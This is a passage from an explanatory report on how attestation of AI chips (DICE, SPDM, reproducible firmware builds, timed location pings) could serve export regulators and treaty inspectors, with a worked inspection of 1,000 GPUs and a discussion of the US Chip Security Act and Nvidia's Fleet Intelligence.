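Outsiders can check open firmware such as Caliptra's by compiling it themselves, as long as the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. For closed firmware, only people with access to the source code can do this, so other customers have to trust them. Several reviewers could compile the code separately and publish the hashes they get. A false hash would then go undetected only if all of them made the same mistake or conspired.

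The reviewers couldn't reproduce the manufacturer's signature without its private key, so they would have to compare the rest of the file and handle the signature separately. They would also need the manufacturer's exact compiler and settings. If the build process puts the date or a random value into each file, the comparison fails even when the code is identical, so the manufacturer has to design the process to avoid this.

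Neither reviews nor reproducible builds can confirm what is in a finished chip's circuits. According to IOActive, a review of a root of trust should ideally examine its circuit design and test the chip's resistance to physical attacks. Such a review can find design flaws and weak protections, but it doesn't show that the factory built every later chip the same way.

An independent reference value would also arrive later than the manufacturer's, and the delay matters most for urgent patches. Each patch changes the firmware's hash, so a customer that accepted only reviewed firmware might have to keep running a release with a known flaw until the reviewer finished. The S.A.F.E. process includes follow-up reviews of incremental changes, which should shorten the wait. The customer could also trust the manufacturer's reference value for an urgent patch for a limited time, but then an attacker who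 controlled the manufacturer's signing key could label malicious firmware as an urgent patch.

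## What attestation could tell a regulator or treaty inspector

An export regulator may want to know whether GPUs sold to a company in Malaysia are still in Malaysia. A treaty inspector may want to know whether a data centre trains only the models its operator has declared. Both would start with the same attestation evidence that the customer in earlier sections receives. A customer who finds that evidence unconvincing can rent from someone else, but an inspector still has to work out what it means.

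### Why governance proposals start with identity and firmware

Some proposals would have the AI chip help enforce the rules, for instance by logging the programs it runs. An operator who could secretly replace the logging firmware could falsify the log, so the inspector needs a signed measurement of the firmware and an identity that ties the measurement to one chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets two minimum requirements for such chips. Secure boot must be at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable it without leaving traces. The chip also needs a private signing key that the inspected party can't secretly read or overwrite. Firmware could then sign records of the code and data that produced a particular model. If the chips are tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, inspectors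 must also examine a random sample of them for damage.

DICE can supply a protected key and bind it to the firmware, but it doesn't provide tamper evidence. Neither DICE nor SPDM records whether someone has opened the accelerator card.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to the AI chip and sealing it in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could verify the chip's approximate location, limit the total computation used to train a model, or let model weights leave the device only in encrypted form. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), calls for an open-source design with checks that can be updated when the rules change. An inspector would then need to know which version of the checks is running, which a signed measurement could show.

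Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough. If a hardware flaw forced owners to replace 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion.

### What DICE and SPDM can answer

| Question | What DICE and SPDM provide | What else the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | a fresh signature that chains to the manufacturer's root certificate | confidence that nobody has copied the key |
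| Is it already registered? | its identity key | a record of that key from an earlier check |
| Which firmware did it start? | the firmware identifier in its certificate, and signed measurements | reference values |
| Is debug mode on? | a certificate flag or a measurement | a manufacturer that reports and documents it |
| Where is it? | nothing | timed replies or a visit |
| Who controls it? | at most, a certificate from an owner | sales, lease and access records |
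| What workload is it running? | nothing | firmware that records workloads, or outside monitoring |

An inspector could easily misread an owner's certificate (the LDevID described earlier) as showing who controls the chip. It shows who enrolled the chip, and the chip can keep the certificate after the owner has leased the whole data centre to someone else.

The workload doesn't affect the evidence. A GPU forecasting the weather and another training a banned model can produce identical measurements if they have the same firmware and settings.

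### Inspecting a data centre with 1,000 registered GPUs

Suppose an operator has declared 1,000 H100s at one site. The inspector has a register with each GPU's public identity key, recorded when the GPU arrived. An inspection could work like this:

1. The inspector sends a fresh nonce for each GPU and sets a deadline of a few minutes.
2. Software on each server passes the nonces to the GPUs through the driver, and returns their signed reports and certificates.
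3. The inspector's own verifier checks the signatures, nonces and revocation status, and looks up each identity key in the register.
4. The verifier compares the firmware identifiers and measurements with reference values, and checks the versions against a required minimum.

A short deadline for the report gives the operator less time to restart a GPU with approved firmware before responding. But even a report that shows approved firmware doesn't show what the GPU ran the day before.

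Say that 985 replies pass every check, 4 match an old firmware release, 2 contain unknown hashes and 9 GPUs don't reply.

Each of the 985 good replies shows that a GPU with a registered identity was switched on and had started approved firmware when it signed the nonce, assuming that its key hasn't leaked and its root of trust worked. The operator also can't count a GPU twice, because if it declared the same 500 GPUs at two sites, their keys would appear twice in the register.

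The four old releases may only show that the operator is slow to install updates. The two unknown hashes could come from altered firmware, the kind of memory repair described earlier, or a release whose manifest the inspector doesn't have.

The nine GPUs that did not respond could be broken, switched off, away for repair or smuggled elsewhere. A network fault or a tenant who refused to pass on the nonce would look the same. The inspector could ask to see the GPUs and test them in a server that the inspector controls.

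The inspector also needs to visit some of the GPUs that passed, because the operator could have relayed their challenges to another building. The inspector could pick 60 GPUs at random from the register and test them on site. If 50 of the 1,000 were elsewhere, this would expose at least one about 96% of the time. If only 5 were elsewhere, the chance would be about 27%.

Attestation challenges can't find chips that nobody registered. An operator could hide 200 extra GPUs by not connecting them to the inspector's software. Baker and colleagues suggest other ways to find undeclared chips, including whistleblower programmes and checks on random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Power measurements could reveal undeclared work at a known site.

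For the inspection itself, the inspector would need the following:

| From the manufacturer | From the operator |
|---|---|
| root and intermediate certificates | a declared site and owner for each GPU |
| current revocation data | software that passes nonces to every GPU, including rented ones |
| manifests for every approved release | records of repairs, sales and replacements |
| the meaning of each measurement | physical access to a random sample |
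| a list linking each GPU sold to its identity key | a way to take those GPUs out of service for testing |

If a tenant's confidential virtual machine is using a rented H100, the operator can't collect the GPU's attestation report without the tenant's cooperation. The external root-of-trust chip on some boards can't substitute for that report.

### Estimating a chip's location

A trusted "landmark server" at a known place can put a limit on how far away a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method. The server sends a signal, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

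distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network could also have caused the delay.

An ordinary SPDM challenge may be too slow to locate a chip this way. If the chip took one second to sign its answer, the formula would place it within 150,000 km of the landmark server, which includes everywhere on Earth. The server could instead set up an encrypted session, then time a short reply that the chip authenticates with a session key.

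Relaying the signal to a more distant chip only adds delay, so it can't make that chip seem closer. But a smuggler who extracted a GPU's key could put it in a small computer in Malaysia, which would answer the server while the GPU worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

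*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares chip location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It recommends timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET expects the cost to be feasible but not trivial, and warns that the methods' shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

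Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already collects some of the evidence an inspector would want. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and has since made it generally available. The service monitors the temperature, power use and faults of a customer's GPUs through an open-source program that the customer installs on each server. The program can read the GPUs' state but not change it.

On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, the program also sends signed evidence, daily or on demand, to Nvidia's verification service, NRAS, which returns a pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation of Hopper GPUs, although the H100 can produce the necessary reports. Customers can download a summary of the results, but an inspector who doesn't trust the customer would need the original evidence, signed over the inspector's own nonce.

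PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's software can estimate a GPU's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as from an internet address. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate a chip's country but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia's two announcements don't describe a location check and mention only "compute zones", which group servers that a customer has enrolled at the same site.

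The program that reports GPUs to Nvidia probably couldn't detect smuggled ones in its present form, because a smuggler has no reason to install it. Nvidia also says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. If that's true, a GPU won't report to Nvidia unless its operator runs the program.

### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have safeguards against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

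A later text shows what the law might require. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it in June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The options include:

- periodic audits at the approved destination
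- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timed pings from a trusted landmark server

In this bill, an "attestation" is a company's statement about its chips. A company could make one without collecting any signed evidence from a GPU.

Huizenga's text would also let the Commerce Department record each exported chip's location and current user, much like the register in the example. The department could require companies to report signs of tampering or false location data. The text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware, and the requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. Timed pings would therefore have to work on existing chip designs and would inherit any weaknesses in how those designs protect their keys.

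Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. An operator who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand.

The industry disagrees with the bill's supporters about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

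The bill wasn't yet law in early December 2026. A July news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) said the Senate's defence bill would include it, along with two other bills on chip exports. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

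### Who should run the verifier

A regulator could start soonest by having Nvidia do the verification, since it already has the reference values, the revocation data and a working service. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that leaving verification to companies also protects privacy, because companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion and the software couldn't read workloads. But Nvidia would then be reporting on its own customers, and each diversion it confirmed could cost it sales. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers.

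A government could run the verifier itself and use its legal powers to follow up missing replies. But its records would be sensitive because they would show where another country's AI chips are and, from their firmware versions, which ones are still open to known attacks. Local law might also forbid an operator to share this data. Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to clarify how its rules apply in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws. An independent verifier could limit the exposure by giving the government details only of chips that fail.

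Under a treaty, each side could run its own verifier on the same reports. The inspectors would first need a nonce that all of them trust. Three inspectors could each pick a random number and use

nonce = H(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ *r*₃).

Once the three verifiers had shared their numbers, each could check that the nonce included its own number and that the signature was therefore new. If one verifier then reported a false result, the other two could expose it. But all three would still rely on the manufacturer's certificates and reference values, so they could all reach the same wrong result.

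The limits of attestation matter most to a government that distrusts the manufacturer. In 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A valid certificate from Nvidia can't settle such a dispute, because firmware with a hidden shutdown feature would pass attestation if Nvidia had approved it.

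Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the manufacturer to a chosen inspector by revoking the manufacturer's key. The inspector could then block urgent patches or approve harmful firmware. Requiring two signatures, as Caliptra does, would stop the manufacturer and the inspector from installing firmware alone, but each could still block the other's firmware.

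Another option is to monitor AI chips with separate devices that both sides have vetted. Every party would use the same simple, open-source design, oversee its manufacture and take apart a random sample of the devices. The devices could record data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. They would also need a trustworthy identity and firmware, but a government could examine them without access to Nvidia's chip designs.
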